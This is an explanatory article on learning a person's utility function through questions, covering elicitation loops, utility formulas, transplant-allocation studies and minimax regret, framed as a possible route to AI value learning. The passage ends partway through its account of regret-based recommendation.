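# Learning a person's utility function by asking questions, as a route to value learning for AI

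## What it means to learn someone's utility function by asking questions

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking them questions, usually so that someone else, or a machine, can choose on their behalf. The answers are used to build a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. Decision analysts developed the method for human clients. Computer scientists began to automate the questioning around 2000, and some people who worry about advanced AI have since asked whether the same procedure could give a powerful system its goals. The proposal is to assume a formula for the person's utility function, ask questions until the answers determine the unknown numbers in it, and let the system act on the result.

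For example, an assistant might have to choose one of three flats for someone. It has scored each flat from 0 to 1 on how quiet it is and how good the commute is. These measured features of an outcome are called attributes. The assistant assumes that the person's utility equals w × quiet + (1 − w) × commute.

| Flat | Quiet | Commute | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.8w |
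| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.6w |
| C | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 − 0.1w |

The unknown w is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much quiet matters relative to the commute. This formula is a parametric model, meaning that its form is fixed in advance and only certain numbers (the parameters) are unknown. Flat B is best if w is below 0.4, flat A if w is above 5/9 (about 0.56), and flat C in between. So the assistant only needs to know which of these three intervals w falls in, not its exact value.

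### What the numbers mean

Contemporary decision theorists typically treat utility as a measure of preference rather than pleasure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. Someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners has a higher utility for giving, regardless of how it affects their mood.

If every option leads to a certain outcome, a ranking of the outcomes is enough to choose by, and any numbers that preserve the ranking will do. When chance is involved, the distances between the numbers also matter, and a ranking of sure outcomes doesn't reveal them. The same encyclopedia entry has an example about whether to take an umbrella when there is a 60% chance of rain. Suppose getting wet has utility 0, carrying the umbrella 5, and walking dry without it 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility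 (the average of the utilities, weighted by their probabilities) of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the three utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the ranking of outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, at 4.4 against 4.

A person's preferences between lotteries show how far apart outcomes are in utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a person who likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best as a holiday, and is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. The same kind of comparison is used in a standard elicitation query called the standard gamble, which asks whether a sure outcome is better than a lottery between the best outcome and the worst. It also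 provides a way to check the flat formula. If w is 0.5, flat C has utility 0.65, so the person should be indifferent between C and a gamble with a 65% chance of a flat that scores 1 on both attributes and a 35% chance of a flat that scores 0 on both.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem guarantees

All of this presumes that the person evaluates lotteries by their expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in 1944 what that presumption amounts to. They put four conditions on a person's preferences among lotteries:

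- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if A, B and C run from worst to best, there is some probability p at which the person is indifferent between B for sure and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.
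- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then mixing each of them with the same chance of some third prize leaves B at least as good as A.

The theorem applies to a finite set of outcomes and a set of lotteries over them that includes every mixture of its members. A person's preferences over these lotteries meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function u such that the person always ranks lotteries by the expected value of u. The function is unique up to a positive linear transformation, so the only changes allowed are multiplying it by a positive constant and adding another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. One person's 0.65 is therefore not comparable with another person's 0.65 without further assumptions.

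The theorem applies only to people whose preferences meet its conditions, which people discussing AI and human values sometimes overlook. There is good evidence that many people's preferences don't meet them. The economist Maurice Allais devised a problem with two choices. The first is between $2,400 for sure and a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between a 33% chance of $2,500 and a 34% chance of $2,400. Many people take the sure money in the first and the chance of $2,500 in the second. If the utility of getting nothing is set at 0, the first choice implies 0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second implies the reverse. An assistant that asked such a person both questions would find no utility function that fits the answers. Theorists disagree about whether the person has made a mistake, since the choices violate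 independence but don't look foolish.

Completeness is doubtful for a different reason. It isn't obvious that a reasonable person must be able to say whether two more people learning to read is better or worse than two more people reaching the age of sixty. If "preference" just means what someone would choose when forced to, completeness is guaranteed. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers understand preference as a judgement that explains the choice, which leaves room for gaps. An interview makes these gaps easy to miss, because a person who has to press one of two buttons will press one, and the assistant will then record a preference where there may have been none.

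Even if someone satisfies all four conditions, the theorem shows only that some u exists. It gives no reason to think that u is a weighted sum of quiet and commute, or that u will be the same next year.

### The loop

Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr described the procedure as an explicit cycle in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (2000). Their example was prenatal testing. The two tests then available could detect chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, but both raised the risk of miscarriage, so the right choice depended on how a particular woman felt about each outcome. Clinicians had often used one "universal" utility function for all patients, which led them to advise testing for every woman over 35. Chajewska and colleagues objected that a single rule rarely suits all women, because the best strategy in their model varied considerably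 with the patient's utilities.

Stripped of the medical detail, the loop runs as follows:

1. Choose the attributes and a formula that turns them into utility.
2. Ask the person a question.
3. Update, by discarding (or marking down) the utility functions that conflict with the answer.
4. If the remaining functions agree closely enough on what to choose, choose it. If not, go back to step 2.

The first step is necessary because nobody can ask about every outcome. In the prenatal model, an outcome depended on five attributes, including the type of test, the state of the fetus and the chance of a later pregnancy. Removing the impossible and very unlikely combinations still left more than 70, and a conventional interview needs a sequence of gambles for each. Writing utility as a sum of smaller functions would cut the unknowns to 27.

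There are two traditions for the updating step. Chajewska and colleagues start from a probability distribution over utility functions, estimated from a database of earlier patients, and revise it after each answer. They stop asking questions when the expected loss from acting on the current recommendation falls below a threshold. *Constraint-based optimization and utility elicitation using the minimax decision criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) describes the other approach, which needs no probabilities. It keeps the feasible utility set, which contains every utility function of the assumed form that fits the answers so far, and judges a recommendation by the largest loss it could cause under any function in that set.

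In the flat example, the feasible utility set starts out as every w from 0 to 1. The assistant asks, "A or B?", and the person picks A. A has higher utility than B exactly when w is above 0.5, so the answer rules out the lower half of the set. Flat B can no longer be the best option, because C has higher utility than B whenever w is above 0.4. The assistant needs to ask another question, because C is best if w is between 0.5 and 5/9, and A is best if w is higher.

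The feasible utility set differs from the option set, which contains the outcomes or actions the assistant can choose. The two are easy to confuse, partly because Boutilier and colleagues use "feasible" for both. Suppose somebody else rents flat C before the second question. The assistant has learned nothing new about the person, so the feasible utility set is unchanged, but the decision is now settled in favour of A. A feasible utility set is tight when it is small enough to settle the decision, so whether it is tight depends on which options are available.

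The questions needn't be about the available options. Asking whether the person would prefer a perfectly quiet flat with a terrible commute to a noisy one next door to work also splits the possible weights at 0.5, though neither flat exists. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) use this separation in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They ask people to compare hypothetical results of a transplant system, whether or not any current policy could produce them, so that the learned utility function remains usable when the available policies change. Their version of the loop takes roughly 40 queries per participant.

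### Value learning, modest and ambitious

Value learning means having an AI system learn what people value from evidence, instead of writing in its goals by hand. Daniel Dewey suggested it in 2011, in "Learning What to Value", according to the LessWrong entry *value learning*. He worried that an agent trained by simple reinforcement would maximise its reward signal at the expense of what its designers cared about. He proposed an agent that holds a pool of possible utility functions and assigns each a probability based on its interactions with the world so far. Chajewska and colleagues had used much the same approach for a medical adviser a decade earlier, but Dewey had a more powerful agent in mind.

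That difference separates two aims with the same name. The more modest aim is to make good decisions for a person in one domain, such as choosing flats or prenatal tests. Somebody has already listed the options, a poor recommendation can do only limited harm, and the person can turn it down. This doesn't require knowing the full utility function. Boutilier and colleagues point out that preferences among unavailable outcomes don't directly matter, and that a near-optimal decision often takes only a fraction of the information needed for the optimal one.

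In *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), Rohin Shah describes the other aim, which is to learn an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about and is good enough for an AI system to maximise more capably than people could. He treats this as a question of definition, so he assumes unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including records of how a person given fake memories behaves in simulated environments. These assumptions let him set aside several practical dangers, such as a system acting on the function before learning has finished, or meeting situations so unlike the training data that the function no longer applies. Even then, Shah expects the ambitious version to be difficult and thinks it is probably the wrong target.

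One objection in the discussion under his essay is that a person with different life experiences would end up with different values, so no amount of simulation will converge on a single function. Shah replied that if so, any scheme in which an AI system optimises the true human utility function is doomed, however the system learns it. In response to the complaint that no such function exists, he also suggested ranking all the courses of action open to the AI system, taking the best, and calling a utility function that favours it the target. Another commenter found this no clearer than the original, because "best" still needs a standard and nobody can say what it is. That seems right, since the reformulation ensures that a target exists but gives no way to recognise it.

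The ambitious version also lacks a clear point at which to stop asking questions. An assistant helping someone choose among three flats can stop once the answers are precise enough to pick one. If a system can invent options nobody has thought of, the full set of options isn't known at the time of the interview, so there is no definite way to judge whether the answers are precise enough.

### Asking people and watching them

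The main alternative to asking is to infer preferences from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning, the best-known version in AI, looks for a reward function that would explain a person's recorded actions. Watching requires no effort from the person and shows what they do when something is at stake. But as Boutilier and colleagues note, it usually takes a lot of data to reach strong conclusions this way. A questioner can ask directly about whatever is still uncertain.

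Behaviour is also more ambiguous than the answer to a well-posed question. Someone who lives in a noisy flat near the station may have a low w, but they may also have viewed the flat on a quiet Sunday or found nothing else in their price range. A query rules out the last two explanations by stating the scores of both flats and stipulating that both are available, but it makes the choice hypothetical.

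Shah argues that any method meant to do better than people do for themselves needs a model of the mistakes they make. This applies to asking questions too, because answering a question is a kind of behaviour. Learning values from what people say about how they want their lives to go assumes that they may be wrong in anything else they do, but not in those statements. Shah considers this assumption better than most models of human mistakes, though still sometimes false. For example, people may say that they want freedom from an AI system's influence when they would have been better off hearing its arguments.

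Some experimental evidence suggests caution about self-report. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm describe a study in which men pointed to the more attractive of two photographed faces and then had to explain the choice. Sometimes the experimenters had swapped the photographs by sleight of hand. Very few of the men noticed, and those who didn't gave reasons for preferring the face they had just rejected. The result most directly undermines people's explanations of their preferences, which the elicitation loop doesn't require. But it also raises some doubt about the choices themselves, since a firm preference should have made the swap easier to notice.

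### How the idea reached AI safety

The idea of measuring desire with gambles goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926. Decision analysts later turned it into a working practice. Chajewska and colleagues based parts of their method on Ronald Howard's measure of what information is worth to a decision (1966) and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's treatment of utility functions over several attributes (1976). The analysts' interviews were long and tiring. Chajewska and colleagues remarked that few people would use a decision tool that needed several hours of their time, and much of the AI research that followed tried to reduce the amount of questioning.

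Craig Boutilier treated the interview as a planning problem in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002), where a question is worth asking only if the likely improvement in the decision outweighs the burden of asking it. A year later, Wang and Boutilier compared procedures for choosing standard gambles to reduce the worst-case loss in as few questions as possible. The typical user in this work was a patient or a customer configuring a product, and none of it was about superintelligence.

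Around 2012, people concerned with "Friendly AI", an older name for advanced AI with goals that are good for humans, searched this literature for tools. Much of the discussion took place on the forum LessWrong, where participants introduced one another to elicitation algorithms, coined a name for extracting utilities from people, and argued over whether an imperfect utility function would be useful. Muehlhauser and Helm posted a draft of their chapter there. They argued that a sufficiently powerful machine would follow any hand-written moral theory so literally that the results would be disastrous, and that human values are too complex, and too hidden from the people who hold them, to write down. They preferred to work from the values people would have under better conditions, and called on economists and AI researchers to extend existing methods of preference acquisition to do this.

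Muehlhauser and Helm wanted to rely mostly on evidence from behaviour and brain activity, not interviews. They saw the inconsistency of people's choices as the obstacle. In 2004, Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen had published algorithms that learn a utility function from inconsistent choices by treating the inconsistencies as random deviations from a "true" function. Muehlhauser and Helm proposed a different explanation. The brain seems to have several systems for assigning value, some of them little more than habit, and one that is deliberate and goal-directed. They suggested that the deliberate system might contain a consistent "hidden" utility function that the other systems obscure. If so, the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions might hold for part of a person even though they fail for the whole person. But this was a conjecture, and their own survey of the neuroscience gives a reason not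 to assume it, because the values it describes shift with what a person is looking at and what that person believes they own.

Preference measurement has since entered mainstream AI through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a reward model to people's judgements of a language model's outputs and use it to train the language model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes utility theory and the economics of preference among the method's origins.

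### What has to be true for the answer to be right

Suppose the assistant finishes its questions and recommends flat A. This is good advice only if four conditions hold. First, the formula must fit the person. Someone who would stop caring about the commute once a flat was quiet enough to work in has no single w, but the assistant will fit one anyway. Second, the answers must narrow w enough to show whether the person would prefer A to C, and to any other flat the assistant may later be free to choose. Third, the assistant must allow for the kinds of errors the person makes. If the true w is 0.45 and the person says "A" by mistake, the loop described above rules out the true w permanently. Fourth, the preferences the person states in the interview must be the ones they would hold on reflection, for example after a winter of making the commute.

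## Choosing the attributes and the formula

Before asking the first question, somebody chooses which attributes to measure and how to combine them into a single number. Whether the assumed formula fits the person depends on both choices. In the flat example, the person's answers can't change either choice, because each answer only narrows the range of w.

### Decisions or outcomes

An interviewer can ask about the decisions a system will make, or about the results of those decisions. Organ transplantation has examples of both. The United States recently adopted a framework called "continuous distribution" for lungs and is considering it for hearts. The framework ranks candidates by a weighted sum of attributes such as medical urgency, expected benefit and distance. To find the weights, the organisers show people two attributes at a time, such as blood type and distance, and ask which is more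 important if all else is equal. Some researchers studying kidneys instead describe two patients and ask who should get the organ.

Zilberstein and colleagues object that such questions conflate means with ends. Someone who gives priority to patient A over patient B is designing part of a mechanism, usually without knowing what that mechanism would do over thousands of transplants. This is why their questions compare whole systems, which they describe by six attributes:

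- life-years gained per donor heart
- one-year survival among patients still waiting
- the share of patients who get a heart within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from poor communities
- the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match
- the distance the hearts travel

In one comparison, the second system had higher waiting-list survival than the first (67.4% versus 53.5%) but a lower transplant rate for patients from poor communities (57.2% versus 62.6%). An optimisation program then calculates which patients to favour.

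The objection seems right when the consequences of a rule are hard to foresee. Another weakness of asking which attribute is "more important" is that the answer depends on how much the attributes vary. If every available flat scores between 0.6 and 0.65 for quiet, the commute will determine most choices even for someone with a w of 0.8.

But system-level attributes can't express every moral view. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) report interviews with 20 people in the United States about who should get a kidney. Some wanted to give lower priority to patients whose past behavior had contributed to their illness. Others thought it unfair to count obesity against someone who couldn't help it. These opinions are about how to treat a particular patient, and two systems with the same six averages could treat that patient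 differently.

### Who writes the list

Zilberstein and colleagues chose their six attributes with clinical experts. Keswani and colleagues began each interview by asking which features of a patient should count, and the answers varied a lot. Almost everyone brought up age without prompting. Many wanted to count a patient's dependents, because they would benefit from the transplant too, but others thought this unfair to patients without children. Most dismissed the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant, but a few saw it as a sign of quality of life.

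Two people can also name the same attribute and mean different things by it. Some participants cared about years on the waiting list because a long wait suggested urgency. Others cared about how long the patient had already suffered, or thought that whoever had queued longest should go first. A weight on "years waiting" would not distinguish these reasons. If the interviewer added a direct measure of urgency, the weight should fall for the first group and stay about the same for people who cared about the queue. So a weight is only meaningful relative to the other attributes on the list. An attribute missing from the list gets no weight, which becomes more dangerous when an AI system optimises the resulting utility function.

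### Attributes that the user defines

Sometimes the attribute a person cares about isn't in the catalogue. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2010), in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, use the example of a "safe" car. A parent may mean one with air bags and child restraints, while a driver of fast cars may mean one with good brakes and roll bars. Their method treats safety as an unknown yes-or-no rule over the catalogue's features, such as "has side air bags and has child restraints". A car's utility is a weighted sum of its ordinary features, plus a bonus b if it satisfies the person's rule.

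The system therefore has to learn the weights, the bonus and the rule, and it does so by asking two kinds of question, such as "Do you prefer this car to that one?" and "Do you consider this car safe?" The answer to the second kind can change what the system learns from the first. Suppose the person looking for a flat wants somewhere suitable for working at home, and prefers C to A. Under the original formula, this preference implies that w is below 5/9. If C is suitable for home working and A isn't, and suitability is worth a bonus of 0.2, the same preference implies only that w is below 7/9. A system that doesn't yet know which flats are suitable has to keep track of both possibilities.

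Learning the full definition of an attribute like "safe" before learning the weights can waste questions. Once the system knows that "safe" requires side air bags, and that no car in the buyer's price range has them, it doesn't need the rest of the definition. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani switch between the two kinds of question according to which uncertainty contributes more to the possible loss. In simulations with 20 yes-or-no features, about 12 questions were enough to halve the largest loss the recommendation could still cause, and the method found the best product after about 35 on average. The simulated users had utilities of exactly the assumed form, so the experiment couldn't show whether that form suits real people. The method also needs a definition that the catalogue's features can express, which rules out something like beauty.

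### What each formula requires

The simplest family of formulas is additive. Each attribute i has its own value function vᵢ, which runs from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best, and a scaling constant λᵢ that says how much the attribute counts:

u(x) = λ₁v₁(x₁) + λ₂v₂(x₂) + … + λₙvₙ(xₙ)

The flat formula is linear, the special case of an additive formula in which each value function is a straight line. A nonlinear additive formula could give more value to raising quiet from 0.2 to 0.4 than to raising it from 0.8 to 1.0.

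A person has an additive utility function if and only if they are indifferent between any two gambles with the same marginals, meaning the same probabilities for each attribute considered separately. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of a silent flat with a perfect commute or a noisy flat with a terrible one. A second gives an even chance of a silent flat with a terrible commute or a noisy flat with a perfect one. Both give a 50% chance of silence and a 50% chance of a perfect commute, so additivity requires the person to be indifferent between them. Many people won't be indifferent. Someone who needs both quiet and a short commute will prefer the first gamble, and someone who wants to be sure of at least one good feature will prefer the second.

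The linear formula also requires that, with the commute fixed, the person be indifferent between a quiet score of 0.5 for sure and a coin flip between 0 and 1.

A multiplicative formula allows attributes to interact. For two attributes it is:

u = a·v₁ + b·v₂ + (1 − a − b)·v₁·v₂

If a and b sum to 1, the last term disappears and the formula is additive. If they sum to less than 1, improving one attribute adds more utility when the other is good. The formula assumes mutual utility independence, a weaker condition than additivity, which means that the person's preferences between gambles on some attributes don't depend on the fixed levels of the others. With three or more attributes, a single constant governs all the interactions, so the formula can't represent preferences in which quiet and commute reinforce each other while quiet and a garden substitute for each other.

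Ralph Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) gives assumptions that are sufficient for a utility function to be either multiplicative or additive. There are only as many assumptions as attributes, and each involves either a trade-off between two attributes or lotteries over one, so a client can reasonably be expected to judge whether they hold. Keeney applied the result to a six-attribute problem about Mexico City's airport.

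A generalised additive formula is a sum of functions over small groups of attributes, and the groups may overlap. Suppose the flat search also covers whether there is a home office. An office makes quiet matter more and the commute matter less, so a natural formula is f₁(quiet, office) + f₂(office, commute). Peter Fishburn worked out in the 1960s when such a formula is accurate. The person must be indifferent between any two gambles that have the same marginals on each group, as Boutilier and colleagues explain in their 2006 paper. In this example, two gambles have the same marginals if they give the same chance of every combination of quiet and office, and of every combination of office and commute. If each group contains a single attribute, this is the additive condition. If one group contains all the attributes, the condition always holds and the formula can represent any utility function.

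The overlap makes the parts harder to interpret. Adding 0.1 to f₁ for every flat with an office, and subtracting 0.1 from f₂ for the same flats, leaves every total unchanged. So you can't tell what the person prefers from f₁ alone. Braziunas and Boutilier (2007) remove the ambiguity in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* by fixing the neighbouring attributes at reference levels. An assistant using their method would say, "Assume that the commute is average. Would you rather have a quiet flat without an office or a noisy flat with one?" Rent and the other attributes can take any values, as long as they are the same for both flats.

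These local questions make up most of the interview, which helps because people have trouble considering more than five or six attributes at once. The assistant must also ask about a few complete outcomes to put the groups on a common scale. It needs two outcomes for each group, one with that group at its best and one with it at its worst, with everything else at the reference level in both.

A non-parametric method restricts the utility function's shape without fixing its formula. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, estimate a utility function over a single attribute, such as the return on an investment. They assume that the function always rises, never faster than a fixed rate, and that each further unit adds no more utility than the one before. The last assumption rules out anyone who likes to gamble. These restrictions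 improved the estimates in simulations, where the simulated investor's utility function satisfied them. With many attributes, linear formulas are still common. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) allows a curved function for one attribute but uses a linear one for several. It assumes that the person has a unique true utility function and answers without error.

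Some formulas have far more unknown numbers to learn than others. The table shows how many each has for ten attributes with four levels each, once the best outcome is set to 1 and the worst to 0.

| Formula | What the person's preferences must satisfy | Unknown numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Indifference between gambles with the same marginals on each attribute, and straight-line value functions | 9 |
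| Additive | Indifference between gambles with the same marginals on each attribute | 29 |
| Multiplicative | Preferences between gambles on some attributes don't depend on the fixed levels of the rest | 30 |
| Generalised additive, five separate pairs | Indifference between gambles with the same marginals on each pair | 74 |
| Generalised additive, nine overlapping pairs in a chain | The same, for the nine pairs | 110 |
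| No structure | Only the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions | 1,048,574 |

With ten attributes, the additive formula has 29 unknowns. Twenty are the utilities of two intermediate levels for each attribute, and nine are scaling constants, since the ten constants must sum to 1. The multiplicative formula has 30 unknowns because its constants needn't sum to 1.

### Why the formula needs some structure

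Nobody can answer the million questions in the last row of the table. Without a formula, it isn't enough to assume that utility functions are monotone, meaning that more of each attribute is better. Zilberstein and colleagues proved this in 2026 for the problem of finding the outcome that maximises the sum of two people's utilities. In the worst case, any procedure that succeeds at least two-thirds of the time needs an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

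The proof uses outcomes on a frontier, where improving one attribute always worsens another. With ten attributes, the frontier includes 252 profiles that score equally well on five attributes and zero on the other five. None of these is at least as good as another on every attribute, so monotonicity doesn't restrict how a person ranks them. Suppose two people each assign utility 1 to an arbitrary collection of these profiles and 0 to everything else on the frontier. The best outcome for the pair is a profile in both collections, if there is one. Finding out whether two arbitrary collections overlap is a standard problem in communication theory, and the number of bits it requires is proportional to the number of profiles, which rises to 184,756 with 20 attributes.

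It matters that the theorem is about two people, because one person with such a utility function could just name a profile they like. But if that person may only compare pairs of profiles, a simpler count gives the same exponential growth. If only one of the 252 profiles has utility 1, the assistant can find it only by including it in a comparison, which may take 126 comparisons.

Neither argument supports the linear formula in particular, since the other structured formulas in the table also avoid the problem. The worst case also involves a very unusual person, who loves one combination of attributes and is indifferent among all the rest. With six attributes, as in the heart transplant study, the construction has only 20 profiles. So the theorem is a good reason to assume some structure when there are many attributes, but the choice of structure has to rest on evidence about people. The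 linear formula does have a much lower minimum number of comparisons, which can grow roughly in proportion to the number of attributes.

### A person whom no weight fits

Suppose the person looking for a flat judges each one by the worse of two features, its quietness and its commute. A silent flat is no use to them if the commute is terrible. Their real utility is the lower of the two features' scores.

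| Flat | Quiet | Commute | Real utility (lower score) | Linear, w = 0.5 | Product of scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| G | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| H | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.3025 |

The assistant starts with flats A, B and C. The person says they prefer C to both A and B, which puts w between 0.4 and 5/9. A weight of 0.5 reproduces both answers. The assistant correctly recommends C.

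Then somebody else rents C, and flats G and H come on the market. The linear utility of G is 0.3 + 0.7w, and that of H is 0.55 whatever the weight. G scores higher for any w above about 0.36, which includes every weight that fits the answers. The assistant recommends G, but the person prefers H by a wide margin, 0.55 to 0.30. Every function in the assistant's feasible utility set favours G, so the set is tight for this decision and the assistant has no warning that anything is wrong. Asking the person to compare A with B would narrow w to between 0.4 and 0.5, but the assistant would still recommend G.

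A richer formula can help, such as a multiplicative utility function, which here is the product of the two scores and puts H just ahead of G. But if H scored 0.5 on both attributes, its product would be 0.25 and the multiplicative formula would also choose G, while the person would still prefer H. The other remedy is to change the attributes, though somebody has to think of the right one. If the assistant measured "the worse of the two scores" as a separate attribute, a linear formula would fit this person perfectly. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani similarly point out that user-defined features can make the remaining preferences much closer to independent.

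### How twenty people chose between kidney patients

The person in this example is invented. Keswani and colleagues looked for the rules that real people use. They asked each participant to imagine being on a hospital committee designing kidney allocation rules, and to explain their reasoning as they chose between two patients in each of three comparisons. The descriptions covered years of life gained, dependents, obesity, working hours, years on the waiting list and serious past crimes. The first comparison set two features that the participant had called relevant against each other. The other two were the same for all 20 participants, of whom 14 chose patient A in one and 12 in the other.

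Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before counting it. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, and one of them explained that losing a parent is an enormous harm whether there is one child or two. Several cared about waiting time only once it reached the five to ten years that patients on dialysis survive on average. A linear formula can't represent rules like these because it gives the second dependent as much weight as the first, but an additive formula can, by giving one and two dependents the same value.

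Interactions are a problem for the additive formula too. Two participants thought that dependents should count only if the children, or the patient, were young. A generalised additive formula could deal with this by putting age and dependents in the same group.

For hard cases, four participants described something like a points system, and P15 gave more points to the features they considered more important. Eight others eventually decided by a single prominent feature, often after discarding features on which the patients were nearly equal. Ignoring small differences can produce preferences that no formula in the table can represent. One participant said that years of life came first and they would look at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within two years. Patient X would gain 10 years and has two dependents, Y would gain 12 and has one, and Z would gain 14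 and has none. The rule favours X over Y and Y over Z, because the years are close in each pair and the favoured patient has more dependents. But it favours Z over X, because their years differ by four. These preferences violate transitivity, so no utility function of any form can represent them.

Four of the 20 participants also changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while explaining their reasons. Two of them changed their view of dependents. Another had said that working hours shouldn't matter, then found during a comparison that they did, as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six participants expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence, and some said that more information about the patients might change their choice. When shown five descriptions of how people decide, many chose assigning weights to features as the closest to their own method. They could say which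 features weighed more, but couldn't give precise weights.

This evidence comes from people's accounts of their own choices, which aren't always accurate. The sample was small, and the researchers chose the two shared comparisons because people in an earlier study had often changed their answers to them, so these comparisons were probably harder than average. The researchers also didn't fit a linear formula to the answers, so we can't tell from the interviews how often it would have predicted the wrong patient.

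Several of the same researchers later built a model around these findings in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025). The model first passes each feature through a rule learned from the person's choices, such as a threshold, and then combines the results in a fixed way. On kidney allocation choices, models of this kind matched or beat the accuracy of earlier ones. This supports learning how people process each feature, but the lack of a consistent improvement also suggests that the simpler models weren't doing badly.

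### In defence of adding things up

A formula can describe someone's reasoning badly and still predict their choices well. Robyn Dawes made the classic case for linear models in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He drew on a large body of research in which linear models predicted numerical results, such as a graduate student's grades, better than expert judgement did. He argued that this holds even for "improper" models, whose weights nobody has optimised. In the heart transplant study too, predictors built on language models did no better than a linear formula.

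The lower-of-two-scores example helps to explain why linear models do so well. For two random flats, with every score from 0 to 1 equally likely, the linear formula with w = 0.5 agrees with the person about which is better in five cases out of six. But in half of these pairs, one flat is better on both attributes, and any sensible formula gets those right. In the other half, where the person has to give something up, the formula agrees with them in only two cases out of three. An adviser mostly faces these harder choices, because people don't need help to reject a flat that is both noisier and further away.

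Dawes's evidence also came from problems where predictions could be checked against an outside standard, such as a student's later grades. When the aim is to learn what a person values, the only available check is the person's own judgement, which an interviewer has to ask for.

Still, the linear formula is a reasonable place to start. It has few unknowns, so a short interview can determine them, and the person can read the weights and dispute them. It works best when the options differ only slightly, because a smooth utility function is close to a straight line over a small range. It is therefore better suited to choosing among similar flats than to guiding a system that can create options very different from any in the interview.

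### Questions that expose a wrong formula

Each condition in the table can be tested. The two even-chance gambles test additivity, and the person who judges flats by their worse feature fails this test because the first gamble is worth 0.5 to them and the second is worth nothing. To test the multiplicative formula, the assistant can ask the same question about quiet at two fixed commute scores. With a perfect commute, this person is indifferent between a quiet score of 0.5 for sure and a coin flip between 0 and 1. But with a commute score of 0.3, they prefer the sure thing, which is worth 0.3 to them, to the coin flip, which is worth 0.15.

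People may find gambles over imaginary flats confusing. A matching question avoids gambles, and Keswani and colleagues suggest asking people to fill in a missing value that would make two options equally good. The assistant could ask, "What commute score would make a perfectly quiet flat as good as one that scores 0.55 on both?" The weights that fit the earlier answers allow a reply of at most 0.25, but this person would say 0.55. The assistant can also ask for reasons, as the kidney interviewers did, since a remark like "I'd never live anywhere noisy, however close it was" points to a threshold or interaction missing from the formula.

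The simplest test is to ask the person to choose between G and H. If they choose H, w must be below about 0.36, but the earlier answers require it to be above 0.4, so no weight fits all three answers. One contradiction could be a slip, so the assistant should try other pairs of one lopsided and one balanced flat. If the person keeps choosing the balanced flat, the formula is wrong.

An assistant designed only to narrow w would never ask this question. It looks for questions where the remaining weights predict different answers, so some weights will fit whichever answer the person gives. The person's answer can contradict the formula only if every remaining weight predicts the same answer and the person gives a different one. To an assistant that assumes the formula is correct, asking such a question would seem to waste the person's time.

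## Narrowing the possible utility functions until a choice is safe

Even if the formula fits the person, the assistant has to decide when it has asked enough questions, because many values of w will usually fit the answers, and they may favour different flats. One way to decide is to work out how much the person could lose if the assistant stopped now and made its recommendation.

### How much a recommendation could lose

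Boutilier and colleagues define this loss in stages. Let U be the feasible utility set, and let x and x′ be two available options. The pairwise regret of choosing x instead of x′ is the most by which x′ could turn out to be better:

R(x, x′, U) = max over u in U of [u(x′) − u(x)]

The max regret of x is its pairwise regret against whichever available option makes that figure largest:

MR(x, U) = max over available x′ of R(x, x′, U)

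The minimax regret is the smallest max regret that any available option achieves, and the assistant recommends the option that achieves it:

MMR(U) = min over available x of MR(x, U)

We can imagine an opponent who sees the recommendation, then picks the utility function in U and the rival option that make the recommendation look worst. "Regret" here means utility lost because of the assistant's ignorance, whether or not the person feels regret. The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the criterion in the 1950s for people unsure about the state of the world. Boutilier and colleagues apply it to a system unsure what its user wants.

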